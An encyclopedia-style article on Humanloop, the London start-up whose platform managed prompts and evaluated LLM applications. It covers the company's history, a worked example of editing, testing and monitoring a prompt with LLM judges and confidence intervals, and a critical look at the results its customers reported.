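# Humanloop's prompt management and LLM evaluation platform: products and customers

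## What Humanloop sold and how it changed, 2020 to 2025

Humanloop was a London start-up that sold software for building applications on large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Companies such as Duolingo, the language-learning app, and Gusto, a payroll firm, used it to write and store prompts, test the models' answers, and monitor how their applications behaved in public use. The company began in 2020 with a tool for labelling text and changed its product in 2022. It later announced that its team was joining the AI developer Anthropic. It then closed the platform on 8 September 2025, according to the notes to one of its conference talks, AI Engineer's *Real ROI* (2024).

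A prompt is the text that an application sends to a model. It includes instructions, often a few worked examples, and whatever the user has typed. Evaluation means judging whether the model's answers are good enough for the job, which a person, a short program or a second model can do. People in the industry call the tools and practices for running such applications LLMOps, though the term never became fully standard. Raza Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, preferred "Foundation Model Ops" in the 2023 Latent Space podcast episode *Building the Foundation Model Ops Platform*.

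### Why language-model software is hard to test

Programmers test ordinary software by checking that a given input produces the expected output. This method soon fails with a language model, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a shop uses a model to draft replies to complaints. Two runs on the same complaint produce two polite drafts, but one offers a refund that the shop does not give. A test that requires one exact text will reject good drafts, while a looser test may accept the one offering the refund.

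In *Humanloop is moving to General Availability*, Habib pointed to two further difficulties. First, a small change in a prompt's wording can alter the model's behaviour a great deal, so an edit that fixes one fault may cause another unnoticed. Second, the person best placed to judge an answer is rarely a software engineer. A lawyer can see that a contract summary has left out a clause, which the engineer who runs the application would probably not notice. But if the company keeps its prompts inside its code, in the version-control system Git, the lawyer has no easy way to read them or try out changes.

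### Labelling text, 2020 to 2022

The founders were not concerned with any of this at first. Habib and Peter Hayes, the chief technical officer, were doctoral students in machine learning at University College London (UCL), and Jordan Burgess, the chief product officer, had helped build Amazon's Alexa. *Humanloop launches a suite of tools to help humans ‘teach’ AI algorithms*, a July 2022 announcement by the investor Index Ventures, also lists two UCL professors, David Barber and Emine Yilmaz, as co-founders. The company went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in the summer of 2020.

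In 2020, a business that wanted to sort its support emails automatically had to train a model on many emails that people had sorted by hand. In law and medicine, lawyers and doctors often did the sorting, and their time is expensive. In *Launch HN* (2020), the post that introduced Humanloop, the founders offered a platform for labelling text and for training and deploying models. They claimed that it needed 5 to 10 times less labelled data.

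The saving was to come from active learning, in which a partly trained model helps choose what people label next. Habib described the procedure in Software Engineering Daily's *Humanloop* (2020), an interview from that November. A team uploaded its documents and labelled a small first batch. The platform trained a model on that batch, scored every remaining document by how much labelling it would improve the model, and put the most useful ones at the front of the queue. The team labelled those, the model updated, and the cycle repeated. If the model had seen plenty of tickets about returned goods but few about late deliveries, tickets about late deliveries came up next. Once the model was accurate enough, the customer could send it live tickets and get back a category and confidence level for each. A confident answer might trigger a standard reply, while a doubtful one went to a person, whose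 correction became new training data.

Scoring the documents was the hard part. The simple method picks those on which the model's predictions are least certain, but predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may not have been trained on similar sentences, in which case a label will help, or the sentence may be so ambiguous that people would disagree about it too, in which case labelling it is mostly wasted effort. Humanloop tried to separate the two cases with Bayesian deep learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the values each of the model's parameters might take, instead of a single best value. If plausible parameter values give conflicting predictions for a document, the model lacks relevant training data, whereas if they all give near-even odds, the document itself is ambiguous.

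Doing this exactly for a model with millions of parameters would take far too much computation, so the company used approximations. Annotators also could not wait hours for a network to retrain, so after each batch the platform quickly updated a subset of the parameters, then ran the full retraining in the background, sometimes overnight.

In a trial with Black Swan Data, a text-analysis company, Humanloop reported that its method reduced labelling by at least 40% and improved performance. The founders' figure of a 5- to 10-fold reduction would mean a saving of 80 to 90%. The gain depends on how repetitive the data are, so one trial cannot show what the method saved elsewhere, and the founders' figure is best read as what they hoped for in favourable cases. In 2023 Habib told Latent Space that he still thought the technique could work extremely well, but that it was hard to turn into a product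 into which other people could plug their own models.

The company's next tool, Programmatic, had the same purpose but relied on rules. An expert wrote them, and the software applied them to a whole collection of text. For example, a rule might tag every email containing the word "refund" as a query about returns. Such rules are crude and mislabel some items, but they cost almost nothing to run. In *Introducing Humanloop Programmatic*, Burgess claimed that data scientists could label millions of items in the time it takes to label hundreds by hand. The program ran on the customer's own machine, which kept the data private, and users could pass the results to Humanloop's main platform to refine them with active learning.

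Programmatic was Humanloop's newest product when the company announced its seed funding on 28 July 2022. Index Ventures led the $2.6 million round, and Y Combinator, LocalGlobe and Albion also took part (Tech.eu, *Index Ventures backs Humanloop with $2.6 million*, 2022).

### The turn to GPT-3

By then, new language models were undermining the labelling business. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no separate training. Habib saw at the time that companies would eventually need much less labelled data, but the model was still awkward to use. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions using people's rankings of its answers, changed his mind. A company that could sort its emails by describing the categories in a paragraph had little reason to pay for even an efficient labelling platform.

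Habib told Latent Space in 2023 that Humanloop had changed its product "a little over a year ago", around the middle of 2022 and close to the day when its lead investor was presenting Programmatic to the press. He remembered the decision as frightening. Humanloop had paying customers, reasonable growth and its investors' money, and it was about to give up that business for a market that hardly existed. He estimated that three or four hundred companies in the world might need a tool for GPT-3 applications.

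Before committing, the founders gave themselves two weeks to find ten companies that would pay to be design partners, based on some drawings and an initial idea. By Habib's account, they had ten on the second day. Ten sales to enthusiasts do not show a large market, and the story is a founder's recollection of a bet that paid off. The better evidence of need is that those companies were already tracking their prompts with a mix of Excel spreadsheets, OpenAI's test page, and analytics tools meant for other purposes.

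The buyers also changed, from machine-learning specialists, who tended to want to build their own tools, to engineers who cared about the finished product and would happily pay for something that helped them finish it sooner. At first nearly all of these engineers worked at start-ups, and Humanloop usually spoke to the founder or the chief technical officer.

### The first product for language models

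The labelling business influenced the early versions. In *Coming soon*, Burgess invited GPT-3 developers to a closed trial while still describing Humanloop as an active-learning platform. In *How to Improve GPT‑3 with Human Feedback*, Burgess proposed having experts correct GPT-3's answers in the existing annotation screens and training a "preference model" on the feedback to predict which answers users would like.

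Humanloop then widened early access in the second half of 2022, between the releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August and ChatGPT in November. In *Announcing*, Habib based his case for the product on feedback, experiments and fine-tuning.

Humanloop's product was built on capturing feedback. A developer replaced the line of code that called OpenAI's model with a call to Humanloop's library, which passed on the request and recorded the input, the output and the model. A second call attached the user's reaction to that record. Few users cast thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, so Humanloop also recorded what people did with an answer and how they corrected it. Habib's example was Sudowrite, a writing tool for novelists, which tracked whether a writer accepted a suggestion, asked for another, or edited it heavily before using it. Those signals correlated closely with the quality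 of the prompt. Corrections, such as a sales email that someone had rewritten before sending, could also later serve as training data.

Customers could use the recorded reactions to compare prompts. A customer chose a measure of success and a few combinations of prompt and model, and a multi-armed bandit divided the live traffic among them. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that tracks how well each option does and sends more requests to the ones doing best, while still sending a few to the others in case the early results were luck. An ordinary A/B test usually keeps the split fixed until the end, so more users get the worse version for longer. Both methods need live users, some of whom get answers from the worse prompt.

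Fine-tuning changed the model itself by continuing its training on the customer's own examples. A customer filtered its records for answers that users had liked, picked a base model and started the job with one click. Fine-tuning could let a smaller model do the same work faster and for less money. Habib also presented it as a defence against competitors, who could all rent GPT-3 but did not have the same feedback data.

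### The CarperAI partnership

In October 2022 CarperAI, a research lab within the open-source collective EleutherAI, announced that it would release a large open model trained to follow instructions, with Humanloop, Scale AI, Hugging Face and a start-up called Multi as partners. The model would be trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind InstructGPT, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Humanloop and Scale AI were to collect and apply the human feedback. Habib's *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* described CarperAI as a subsidiary of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and gave the model's planned size as 70 billion parameters. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* covered the plan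 in the week that Stability AI announced a $101 million funding round.

The 70-billion-parameter model does not seem to have come out. CarperAI's public repository for it, *instructgpt* (2022), held a list of open research questions under the placeholder "BigModelName" and was last changed on 8 November 2022, four weeks after it was created. None of the ten most recently updated models on CarperAI's Hugging Face page is that size. A 13-billion-parameter chatbot did come out, in April 2023 according to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*. Stability AI built it on Meta's LLaMA instead of training a model from scratch, used public collections of human feedback, and did not mention Humanloop in its announcement.

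Louis Castricato, who founded CarperAI and left in the summer of 2023, later said in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* that running this kind of training on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters took about a hundred GPUs and an "insane" number of tricks to keep it stable. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's training library of the same name and was presented at a leading language-processing conference in December 2023. None of Humanloop's founders is listed as an author, and the partnership seems to have been a brief departure from the company's main work.

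### From user feedback to evaluation and agents

Habib told Latent Space in 2023 that developers need evaluation at three points: while drafting a prompt, while the application is live, and whenever they change something that already works. Humanloop's commercial product had always handled the live stage well, because users judged the outputs. For evaluation before release, when there are no users, the company had only a private trial version.

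A two-person start-up could accept this, since it could release a feature and see what happened. By 2023 Humanloop was selling to Duolingo and Gusto, and companies of that size wanted some assurance about a feature before their customers saw it. More people at these companies also had a stake in the wording of prompts, including product managers and subject experts who did not write code. By the time the interview came out, Humanloop had added Evaluators, which used a program or a language model to score samples of a customer's traffic.

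The applications were also growing more complicated. The first ones made a single call to a model. Later ones fetched documents for the model to read before it answered (retrieval-augmented generation), or worked as agents, in which a model carries out a task over several steps and calls other software along the way. An engineer could not tell from a thumbs-down on the final answer which step had gone wrong, so customers needed a record of all the steps and a way to test them individually.

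Humanloop had rebuilt itself around these needs by the time it opened the full platform to all businesses, a step known as general availability. Habib's announcement is undated but probably dates from December 2024, because it linked to a companion post by Hayes, *A look back at 2024*, that reviewed the year's releases. Habib wrote that Humanloop had grown from a simple system for A/B testing prompts into a full evaluation platform, and he compared evaluations to the unit tests that programmers run on ordinary code. Customers now kept their work in four types of file, for prompts, tools, evaluators and "flows", which traced applications with several steps. Humanloop no longer pitched fine-tuning, a main selling point two years earlier.

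In the same post he put the company's total funding at $8 million, more than two-thirds of it in addition to the 2022 seed round. He named Y Combinator's Continuity fund, Index Ventures and LocalGlobe as backers, along with the founders of the software companies Datadog and Segment. The company remained small; Y Combinator's *Humanloop* lists a team of 14.

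## How a team changed, tested and monitored a prompt

In its last years, Humanloop organised work on a prompt as a loop. Someone edited the prompt, the platform recorded what the model did with it, the team tested the new wording on saved cases, and live use supplied more cases. In an invented example, the shop's draft replies to complaints sometimes promise refunds that it does not give, so the customer-service manager wants to change the instructions.

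### Editing a Prompt

Humanloop wrote "Prompt" with a capital letter for the object it stored, which held more than wording. A Prompt contained a template, the choice of model, the model's parameters and any tools, meaning outside functions that the model could call. In Humanloop's .prompt file format, the shop's Prompt might look like this:

```
---
model: gpt-4o
provider: openai
endpoint: chat
temperature: 0.7
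---
You draft replies to customers of an online shop.
Offer a refund only if this policy allows it: {{policy}}
The customer wrote: {{complaint}}
```

The lines between the dashes are settings. Temperature, for example, controls how much the model's wording varies from run to run. The names in double curly brackets are inputs, which the application fills in at each call. A real file also had tags around the template text to mark it as standing instructions.

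According to Humanloop's *Prompts*, changing the template, model, parameters or tools created a new Version. The platform identified each Version by a hash, a code computed from those contents, so the same settings gave the same Version whether they came from the web editor or a program. For example, the shop has a new Version if the manager rewrites the line about refunds, but not if another customer complains.

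The team kept the complaint outside the Version so that they could compare wordings. Humanloop could run the same 200 complaints through two Versions, or group thousands of live calls under one Version. If the shop had pasted each complaint into the template, every call would have created a new Version with a single result, and the team could not have told which wording worked better. For the same reason, all Versions of a Prompt had to perform the same task, so a new task needed a new Prompt.

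The manager could make the change in the web editor without waiting for a software release. Engineers could instead keep their prompts in code, which let them build more complex applications and save each prompt with the program that used it. But this made it harder for the manager to take part, and Humanloop recommended the editor for teams whose subject experts wrote the prompts. Teams that used the editor could still copy the .prompt files back into Git. The other file types, which eventually included Datasets and Agents, also had Versions.

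### Calling the model and recording the result

The shop's application could reach the model in two ways. The simpler way, also used in the early product, was to send each request through Humanloop, which fetched the current Version, filled in the template and saved the result as a Log. The engineers wrote a single call and could switch models without changing their code. But each request made an extra trip across the network, and the shop's drafting tool stopped working if Humanloop went down. Humanloop suggested that customers who could not tolerate this buy an enterprise agreement on service levels.

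Alternatively, the application called the provider itself and sent Humanloop the Log afterwards. This suited companies that ran their own models or needed fast answers. Humanloop's *Overview*, from an earlier edition of the documentation, said this added no delay and put no extra servers between the application and the model. That was true only if the application kept its own copy of the Prompt, because fetching it from Humanloop for each request would have added a delay.

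With direct calls, engineers also had to make sure each Log was recorded under the right Version. According to Humanloop's *Log to a Prompt*, they could give the identifier of an existing Version or send the full prompt, in which case the platform created a new Version if it had not seen that prompt before. A wrong identifier would have recorded one Version's answers under another and made any later comparison unreliable.

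### Applications with several steps

On 15 September 2024, Humanloop released Flows, its files for tracing applications with several steps. The shop would need a Flow if its application first searched a library of policies and then drafted a reply.

An engineer put a short marker, called a decorator, above each of the program's three functions, which handled the whole task, the search and the model call. Each time the program ran, every marked function produced a Log, and Humanloop grouped these Logs into a trace. The engineer also chose which settings, such as the source the program searched, defined the Flow's Version.

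A Flow's Evaluators could read every Log in the trace, so the shop could check separately whether the search had found the right policy and whether the draft had followed it. Humanloop's *Flows* required teams to start these evaluations from code, although they could test a single Prompt from the web page. The manager could therefore test a change of wording without an engineer, but needed one to test the whole application.

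### From Logs to a Dataset

To build a test set, the manager filtered the Prompt's Logs, for instance by Version, and added the useful ones to a new or existing Dataset, as described in Humanloop's *Create a Dataset from existing Logs*. Teams could also upload a spreadsheet or send cases from a program. Each case, called a Datapoint, held the inputs and, optionally, a target answer.

The team could use real complaints from Logs as test cases instead of inventing them, but this had two drawbacks. The model's answer in a Log might be the mistake the team wanted to remove, so someone had to check it before using it as a target. What the score measured also depended on which Logs the team chose. A random sample estimates how well the Prompt does in ordinary use but may contain hardly any refund disputes. A set of refund disputes tests the manager's change well, but its pass rate will not match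 the one in live use.

### Choosing Evaluators

Humanloop offered three kinds of Evaluator, each of which took a Log and returned a judgment. The table's information on cost, speed and return types comes from Humanloop's *Evaluators*, and its guidance on reliability comes from *Evaluation*, by the rival platform Langfuse.

| | Code | LLM-as-judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, even for many Logs | A fraction of the human cost | Often the highest |
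| Speed | Fast | At least one model call per Log | Often the slowest |
| Reliability | Same result every time, but cannot assess meaning | Can assess tone and meaning, but needs checking against people | The most reliable |
| Could return | True/false or a number | True/false or a number | A number, one or more options from a list, or text |

Code suits checks with exact rules. In Humanloop's *Set up a code Evaluator*, a short Python function checked that a Prompt for sorting queries had returned one of ten permitted categories. A second function passed an answer only if it exactly matched the Datapoint's target. Only the first function could also run on live traffic, because the second needed a target and live requests don't have one.

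A rule can easily measure the wrong thing. Humanloop's tutorial *Use external Evaluators* built an assistant for children's questions and counted an answer as easy to understand if it was under 100 characters long. That rule would have passed a short piece of nonsense and failed the tutorial's own sample answer, which took about 185 characters to explain nightfall by comparing the Earth to a spinning top.

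The shop could use code to find the word "refund" in a draft, but not to decide whether the offer followed the policy. A language model can attempt that judgment on every draft. Langfuse warned that such a judge lacks an expert's context and may share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if both come from the same family. It also advised asking the judge for a pass or fail instead of a mark out of five. The manager's judgment would be better than the model's, but she could not read every draft after every edit. The shop could sensibly use code to check length and format and a model to check the refund policy, and have the manager review a sample of the model's verdicts.

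Humanloop could run code and LLM judges on its own servers. If an Evaluator needed software that those servers lacked, the customer ran the Evaluator and sent its judgments to Humanloop.

### The release gate

In an offline evaluation, Humanloop ran the chosen Version on every Datapoint, applied the Evaluators to the resulting Logs and combined each Evaluator's judgments into a score. A team could read the scores on a web page or make release depend on them, as Gusto did.

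Humanloop's *Evals CICD Improvements* (2024) included a sample report from such a check. It compared two Versions of an application, using 40 Logs and 120 judgments in total. The share of exact matches fell from 0.80 to 0.65, and the reasoning score fell from 0.30 to 0.05. The report flagged the reasoning score twice, for being below a threshold of 0.5 and for dropping by 0.25. If the Logs were split evenly, each Version was tested on only 20 cases, and the fall in exact matches amounted to three answers.

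That October, Humanloop (2024) added a threshold setting for each Evaluator to its standard evaluation command, which then returned whether the average score had met the threshold. A script could run this command whenever an engineer proposed a code change and block the change if the score fell short. The team had to build much of this itself. Humanloop's *Set up CI/CD Evaluations*, a guide to running these checks with GitHub's automation service, stopped at the first step with a note that it was under development. By contrast, Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* (2026) offered a ready-made GitHub component for this.

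Such a gate also did not cover every release. The manager could edit the Prompt and deploy it from the web page without changing the code, so an automatic check on code changes would never start. The shop could close this gap by sending her edits through Git or by requiring an offline evaluation before anyone deployed a Version.

### How much a score of 89% proves

Suppose the shop tests the manager's new Version on 200 complaints and requires 90% of the drafts to pass. Only 178 pass, or 89%, so the gate blocks the Version. Even if every judgment is correct, those 200 complaints are only a sample of what customers might write, and another 200 would give a somewhat different score.

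When Humanloop still sold labelling tools, its chief executive, Habib, argued in *Why you need to calculate error bounds on your test metrics* for reporting the uncertainty in test scores, and called it "kind of crazy" that so few people did. His method adds one half to each of the counts of right and wrong answers and uses the results as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible true score is. The range between the distribution's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% credible interval.

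For the shop, the parameters are 178.5 and 22.5, and the interval runs from about 84% to 93%, so the Version's true pass rate could be comfortably above the 90% target or clearly below it. A Version with a true pass rate of exactly 90% would fail this gate on more than two in five random sets of 200 complaints.

The shop can test around 900 cases, which would narrow the interval to about two points either side of the score. If wrong refunds are expensive, it can require the bottom of the interval to reach 90%, which would take about 188 passes out of 200. If the main question is whether the new Version beats the old one, it should run both on the same complaints and read the drafts whose result changed. Twelve repaired drafts and one newly broken one are good evidence of improvement, even if the intervals for the two overall scores overlap. Humanloop's sample report from September 2024 printed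 single scores without intervals, so a team that followed Habib's advice would have had to add them itself.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A larger Dataset does not correct an Evaluator's errors. Suppose the shop's LLM judge passes 95% of good drafts but also 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 drafts from a Version with a true score of 80%, it passes 76 of the 80 good ones and 6 of the 20 bad ones, for a measured score of 82%. Out of 100 drafts from a Version with a true score of 60%, it passes 57 of the 60 good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones, for a measured score of 69%. The measured gap between the two Versions is 13 points, while the true gap is 20.

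The distortion can be reversed if the team knows the judge's error rates:

true score = (observed score − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

Here 0.30 is the share of bad drafts that the judge passes, and 0.95 is the share of good drafts that it passes. If this judge had produced the 89% at the gate, the corrected score would be about 91%, and the gate would have blocked a Version that probably met the target. The correction also widens the interval from 84%–93% to roughly 83%–97%, not counting any error in the two rates.

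To find those rates, people must label some of the answers the judge graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure, which uses a 1978 formula for imperfect medical screening. The simulated judge passed 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each true score, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values of the true score. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

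Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge answers from six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The raw scores were biased for all six models. The correction removed most of the bias, but the corrected intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide on average. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise estimate than measuring the score directly from the same human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. A team with a hard task and 200 expert labels may therefore get a more precise score for a single Version by using the labels without the judge.

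The judge is more useful when a team can label outputs once and apply the same correction to many later Versions. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on each Version, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where it did not. Two judges graded biology answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgments put it about 12 points behind because both judges were much worse at grading its answers. Applying one shared correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. Using separate human labels for each model and a more stable formula put Gemma ahead, but exaggerated its lead to about 14 points.

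The danger is greatest when a new Version switches models, because two wordings for the same model will usually differ less than two models do. A change of wording could still distort the scores. If the manager's instructions make the drafts sound more confident, and the judge now passes half of the bad ones, a Version with a true score of 75% will appear to score 84%. It will seem better than the old Version, which appeared to score 82%, although it is really five points worse. The safest remedy is to have people label some answers from each Version and measure the judge's errors separately for each. Humanloop had the features needed for this, since its Evaluators could judge other Evaluators and a Dataset could hold the test cases.

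### Deployment and monitoring

Once the shop was satisfied, it could put the new Version live by moving a label. Teams tagged Versions with environments such as "staging" and "production", and the application requested whichever Version carried the production label. Moving the label changed the application's behaviour without a code change, and a team could undo a bad release by moving it back. Humanloop's *Manage Environments* warned that renaming an environment took effect at once and could break live systems. Another risk was that every new file went straight to the default environment, which was production unless the team had changed it.

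To monitor a live Prompt, the team attached Evaluators to it and switched on automatic running. Humanloop's *Monitor production Logs* describes how the platform then judged each new Log, plotted the average over time and let the team sort the Logs by result. Human feedback came separately, from users or from experts who reviewed a small sample of Logs in detail. This monitoring had largely replaced the early product's bandit experiments, which the final documentation covered only in its guides to the previous version.

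If a customer threatened legal action and the shop's model responded by offering a refund, the manager could open that Log in the editor, try another wording of the prompt on the same complaint and add the case to the Dataset. The next Version would then have to handle that case correctly before release.

Over time, the Dataset fills with cases that earlier Versions of the Prompt got wrong. A Version that scores 85% on this year's Dataset may therefore be better than one that scored 90% on last year's, so the team has to compare old and new Versions on the same Version of the Dataset. To estimate how often customers receive a good reply, it also needs a separate random sample of recent Logs that nobody has used to tune the Prompt.

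## What customers reported and how far it can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about Humanloop's results comes from customer stories that the company published on its own website to attract buyers. Humanloop chose which customers to feature, so companies that tried the platform and gave up do not appear. None of the stories has a control group, such as a similar team that built the same thing without Humanloop. Most of the figures compare a customer before and after it adopted the platform, when much else also changed. The stories are more reliable as descriptions of how people worked, because named managers at the customers vouched for the details.

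### Support enquiries at Gusto

Gusto's AI assistant, Gus, produces reports and answers small businesses' questions about payroll and personnel. According to Humanloop, Gusto kept a Dataset of real customer queries on the platform and tested every prompt or model change against it. Humanloop posted the accuracy score next to each proposed code change, and Gusto's release system blocked deployment if the score was too low.

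Support staff supplied many of the test cases through Gus Studio, Gusto's in-house tool, where they reviewed real conversations, refined Gus's replies and added cases to the Datasets in Humanloop. A daily report listed conversations that needed attention, with links to the records in Humanloop. Edward Kim, Gusto's co-founder, said he began each day by reading these conversations.

According to the customer story about Gusto, AI resolved 10% of customer enquiries without a human agent before the company adopted Humanloop and 30% afterwards. Gusto hoped to raise this share, known as the deflection rate, above 50%. The story also says the platform saved "millions" in support costs, but gives no exact amount or calculation.

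The headline figures on the same page describe a threefold improvement in "AI app accuracy", which is different from deflection. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, so it cannot triple if it starts above a third. Suppose Gus attempts 125 of every 1,000 enquiries and resolves 100. If Gusto then lets it attempt 375 and it resolves 300, deflection triples from 10% to 30%, but the share of attempts that succeed is still 80%. Deflection can also rise if customers give up after a poor answer and the company counts their enquiries as resolved. Humanloop did not define "resolved" or date the two figures.

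Gusto also chose to build rather than buy most of its generative-AI tools, according to the episode notes for High Agency, Humanloop's podcast. Kim explained why in Humanloop's *Lessons from Gusto's $9.5 billion journey with Eddie Kim & Ali Rowghani*. Gusto's support agents had started with another company's AI assistant, which searched help articles. But that supplier did not know, for example, whether a customer bought health insurance through Gusto, and Gusto was reluctant to share such personal data. An assistant that could approve a worker's holiday would also need access to the customer's account, which Gusto did not want to give to an outside company.

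A separate in-house team built Gus, starting with new code and releasing changes weekly, according to SaaStr's account of a talk by Kim and Gusto's chief executive, Josh Reeves. This fits with Humanloop's story, since a company can build an assistant and buy the software that tests it. But a release gate can stop changes that make the assistant worse without producing any improvements, so the rise from 10% to 30% must also have depended on what Gus could look up and do. Gusto's engineers wrote that part.

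Kim described something closer to a controlled test, in which Gusto gave some support agents the assistant it had bought and others its own version, then compared the two. Gusto also found that agents closed cases faster and customers were more satisfied when agents used an AI assistant. But these comparisons measured the assistants, not Humanloop's contribution to them. The interview was also a friendly setting, because the guest host, Ali Rowghani, had invested in Gusto and had run YC Continuity, one of Humanloop's backers.

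### Faster releases at Filevine and Dixa

Filevine sells case management software to law firms. Its legal experts used to try out prompts in spreadsheets and pass them to product managers and engineers, who built them into the product. After release, the AI team could not see what the model was producing. Brianna Connelly, who joined as vice-president of data science in May 2023, learned about Humanloop from Habib's interview with Latent Space.

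With Humanloop, the legal experts judged outputs and left comments in the web application, and the team could change a live prompt without redeploying the product. Humanloop reported that this cut Filevine's iteration cycle from three days to five minutes and saved an average of 16 hours a week on evaluation and prompt management. The five-minute figure is believable if it covers only changing a prompt and putting it live, because most of the three days was probably spent waiting for the next person in the process. But a lawyer could not check many legal letters in five minutes, so a careful evaluation must have taken longer.

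Filevine also had to protect its clients' confidential documents, so it ran the whole Humanloop application in a private cloud on Amazon's servers and controlled the encryption keys itself. This describes a specific installation, so it is better evidence than an estimate of hours saved. It means Humanloop could meet at least one customer's strict security rules.

The revenue claim is much less clear. The story's title describes Filevine as "Doubling Annual Revenue", and according to its opening, the company's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) nearly doubled. But the headline figure below them applies the doubling only to revenue from AI products. If AI products brought in a tenth of Filevine's revenue, doubling their sales would raise the total by only 10%.

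The narrower claim is easier to believe. SiliconANGLE's *Filevine raises $400M for its legal case management platform* (2025) reports that when Filevine announced $400 million of funding in September 2025, one of its investors put the company's AI revenue growth at about 130% in a year, so that revenue had more than doubled. The investor had an interest in a good figure, and the figure probably covers a later period than Humanloop's story. It also doesn't explain why sales grew.

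Filevine launched six AI products within a year, but its success with AI began before it used Humanloop. Its first AI product, DemandsAI, drafts the letters lawyers send to the other side before a lawsuit. It was already on sale when Connelly arrived and had quickly raised revenue. In its story, Humanloop also credits part of the later growth to Filevine's investment in its own AI infrastructure.

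Dixa, which makes customer-service software, reported a similar increase in speed. According to Humanloop, Dixa released nine AI features, tripled the pace of its releases and saved 10 hours a week across its product, engineering and machine-learning teams. Dixa had more than 40 engineers, so the time saved came to less than 15 minutes a week for each of them. That saving is plausible, but it can hardly explain why releases became three times as fast.

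The arrival of better language models probably explains more of it. Dixa had previously built AI features by training its own models, which needed large amounts of data and many rounds of adjustment. It switched to OpenAI's models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Daniele Alfarone, its senior director of engineering, said the company quickly realised they would let it build features faster. Dixa had also invested $43 million in its tools, including those for automation and analytics, before ChatGPT appeared. The before-and-after comparison therefore combines the effects of new models, earlier spending and Humanloop. The starting point is also unclear, because nine features at triple the pace implies three in an earlier period of the same length, while the story describes Dixa as stuck in research and prototyping.

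Alfarone's account of daily work is more useful. Dixa tested every new model in Humanloop before deciding whether to use it, and required its AI features to be at least 95% accurate. It combined Humanloop's records with its own engineering data in a dashboard that tracked errors and computing costs, which helped it price new features. Alfarone also held weekly demonstrations and kept a leaderboard to encourage teams to experiment. Those habits may also have sped up releases, and Dixa could have adopted them with another tool.

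### A cheaper model at FMG

FMG, a marketing platform for financial advisers, used language models to answer support emails and check its customers' websites for regulatory compliance. Humanloop reported that FMG fine-tuned smaller models, showed that they matched GPT-4's performance, and cut costs 15-fold. A 15-fold cut leaves about 6.7% of the original cost, which agrees with the "93% cheaper" figure in Humanloop's customer overview.

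The smaller models produced the saving, and testing with Humanloop's Evaluators and Datasets gave FMG a reason to trust them. This mattered because replacing GPT-4 without testing the substitute would be risky for a company in a regulated industry. But the story doesn't include the size of the test or the scores, so the reported "matched" performance could include a loss of quality that the test was too small to detect.

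FMG had considered building its own evaluation tool but decided it would be too complex to build and maintain. Dixa reached a similar conclusion after estimating the work involved. Their decisions are some evidence that the software was worth paying for, although neither story includes the price.

### Hours saved at Twain and non-engineers at Athena

Twain makes an AI assistant that helps salespeople write messages. Its linguists were responsible for the prompts, but the prompts were in the code, so the linguists needed an engineer for every change. Engineers also had to fetch the model's outputs from a database whenever the linguists wanted to judge them. According to Humanloop, moving this work to the platform saved about $70,000 per team per year.

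The story lists enough detail to check the $70,000 figure: 6 to 8 engineering hours and 5 to 10 prompt-engineering hours saved each week. That totals 11 to 18 hours a week, or 572 to 936 hours over 52 weeks, which implies a value of roughly $75 to $122 an hour. This is a plausible cost for skilled technical staff once it includes taxes, benefits and other overheads.

The story also lists two days of data-science time saved for each new prompt. If a team wrote one new prompt a month, that would add about 190 hours a year and lower the implied rate to between $62 and $92 an hour. The claim is therefore reasonable if the hour estimates are right. But Twain gained $70,000 only if it spent less on staff or used the time for something equally valuable, and the platform's price would reduce the gain.

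Athena, which supplies companies with executive assistants, extended this kind of access to people who were not AI specialists. It built a library of prompts and automated tasks for its staff, including one that assessed possible matches between clients and assistants. Humanloop reported that over 1,000 Athena team members used language models in their work and, in its customer overview, that more than 600 assistants used Humanloop itself. Both numbers could be right, since some staff may have used models outside Humanloop or the pages may date from different times.

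Nathan Labenz, an adviser to Athena, gave a more independent account in the spring of 2023 on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The Great AI Implementation with Raza Habib of Humanloop*. He disclosed that he was a customer and said that Humanloop had not paid for the interview. He had wanted a place to try models from several companies, a permanent record of what the assistants did with them, and an easy way to turn a successful prompt into an automated step. He had not yet used Humanloop's experiment and feedback tools. So at least one customer bought Humanloop for its editor and records, not for the evaluation features it later advertised most heavily.

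### Duolingo and Vanta

Duolingo and the compliance software company Vanta were among the best-known companies named in Humanloop's publicity, but Humanloop seems to have published no results for either. Habib wrote in his announcement of general availability that Duolingo's linguists refined prompts to create engaging lessons. AI Engineer's *Raza Habib*, a speaker profile that dates the launch to November 2024, repeats this without adding figures.

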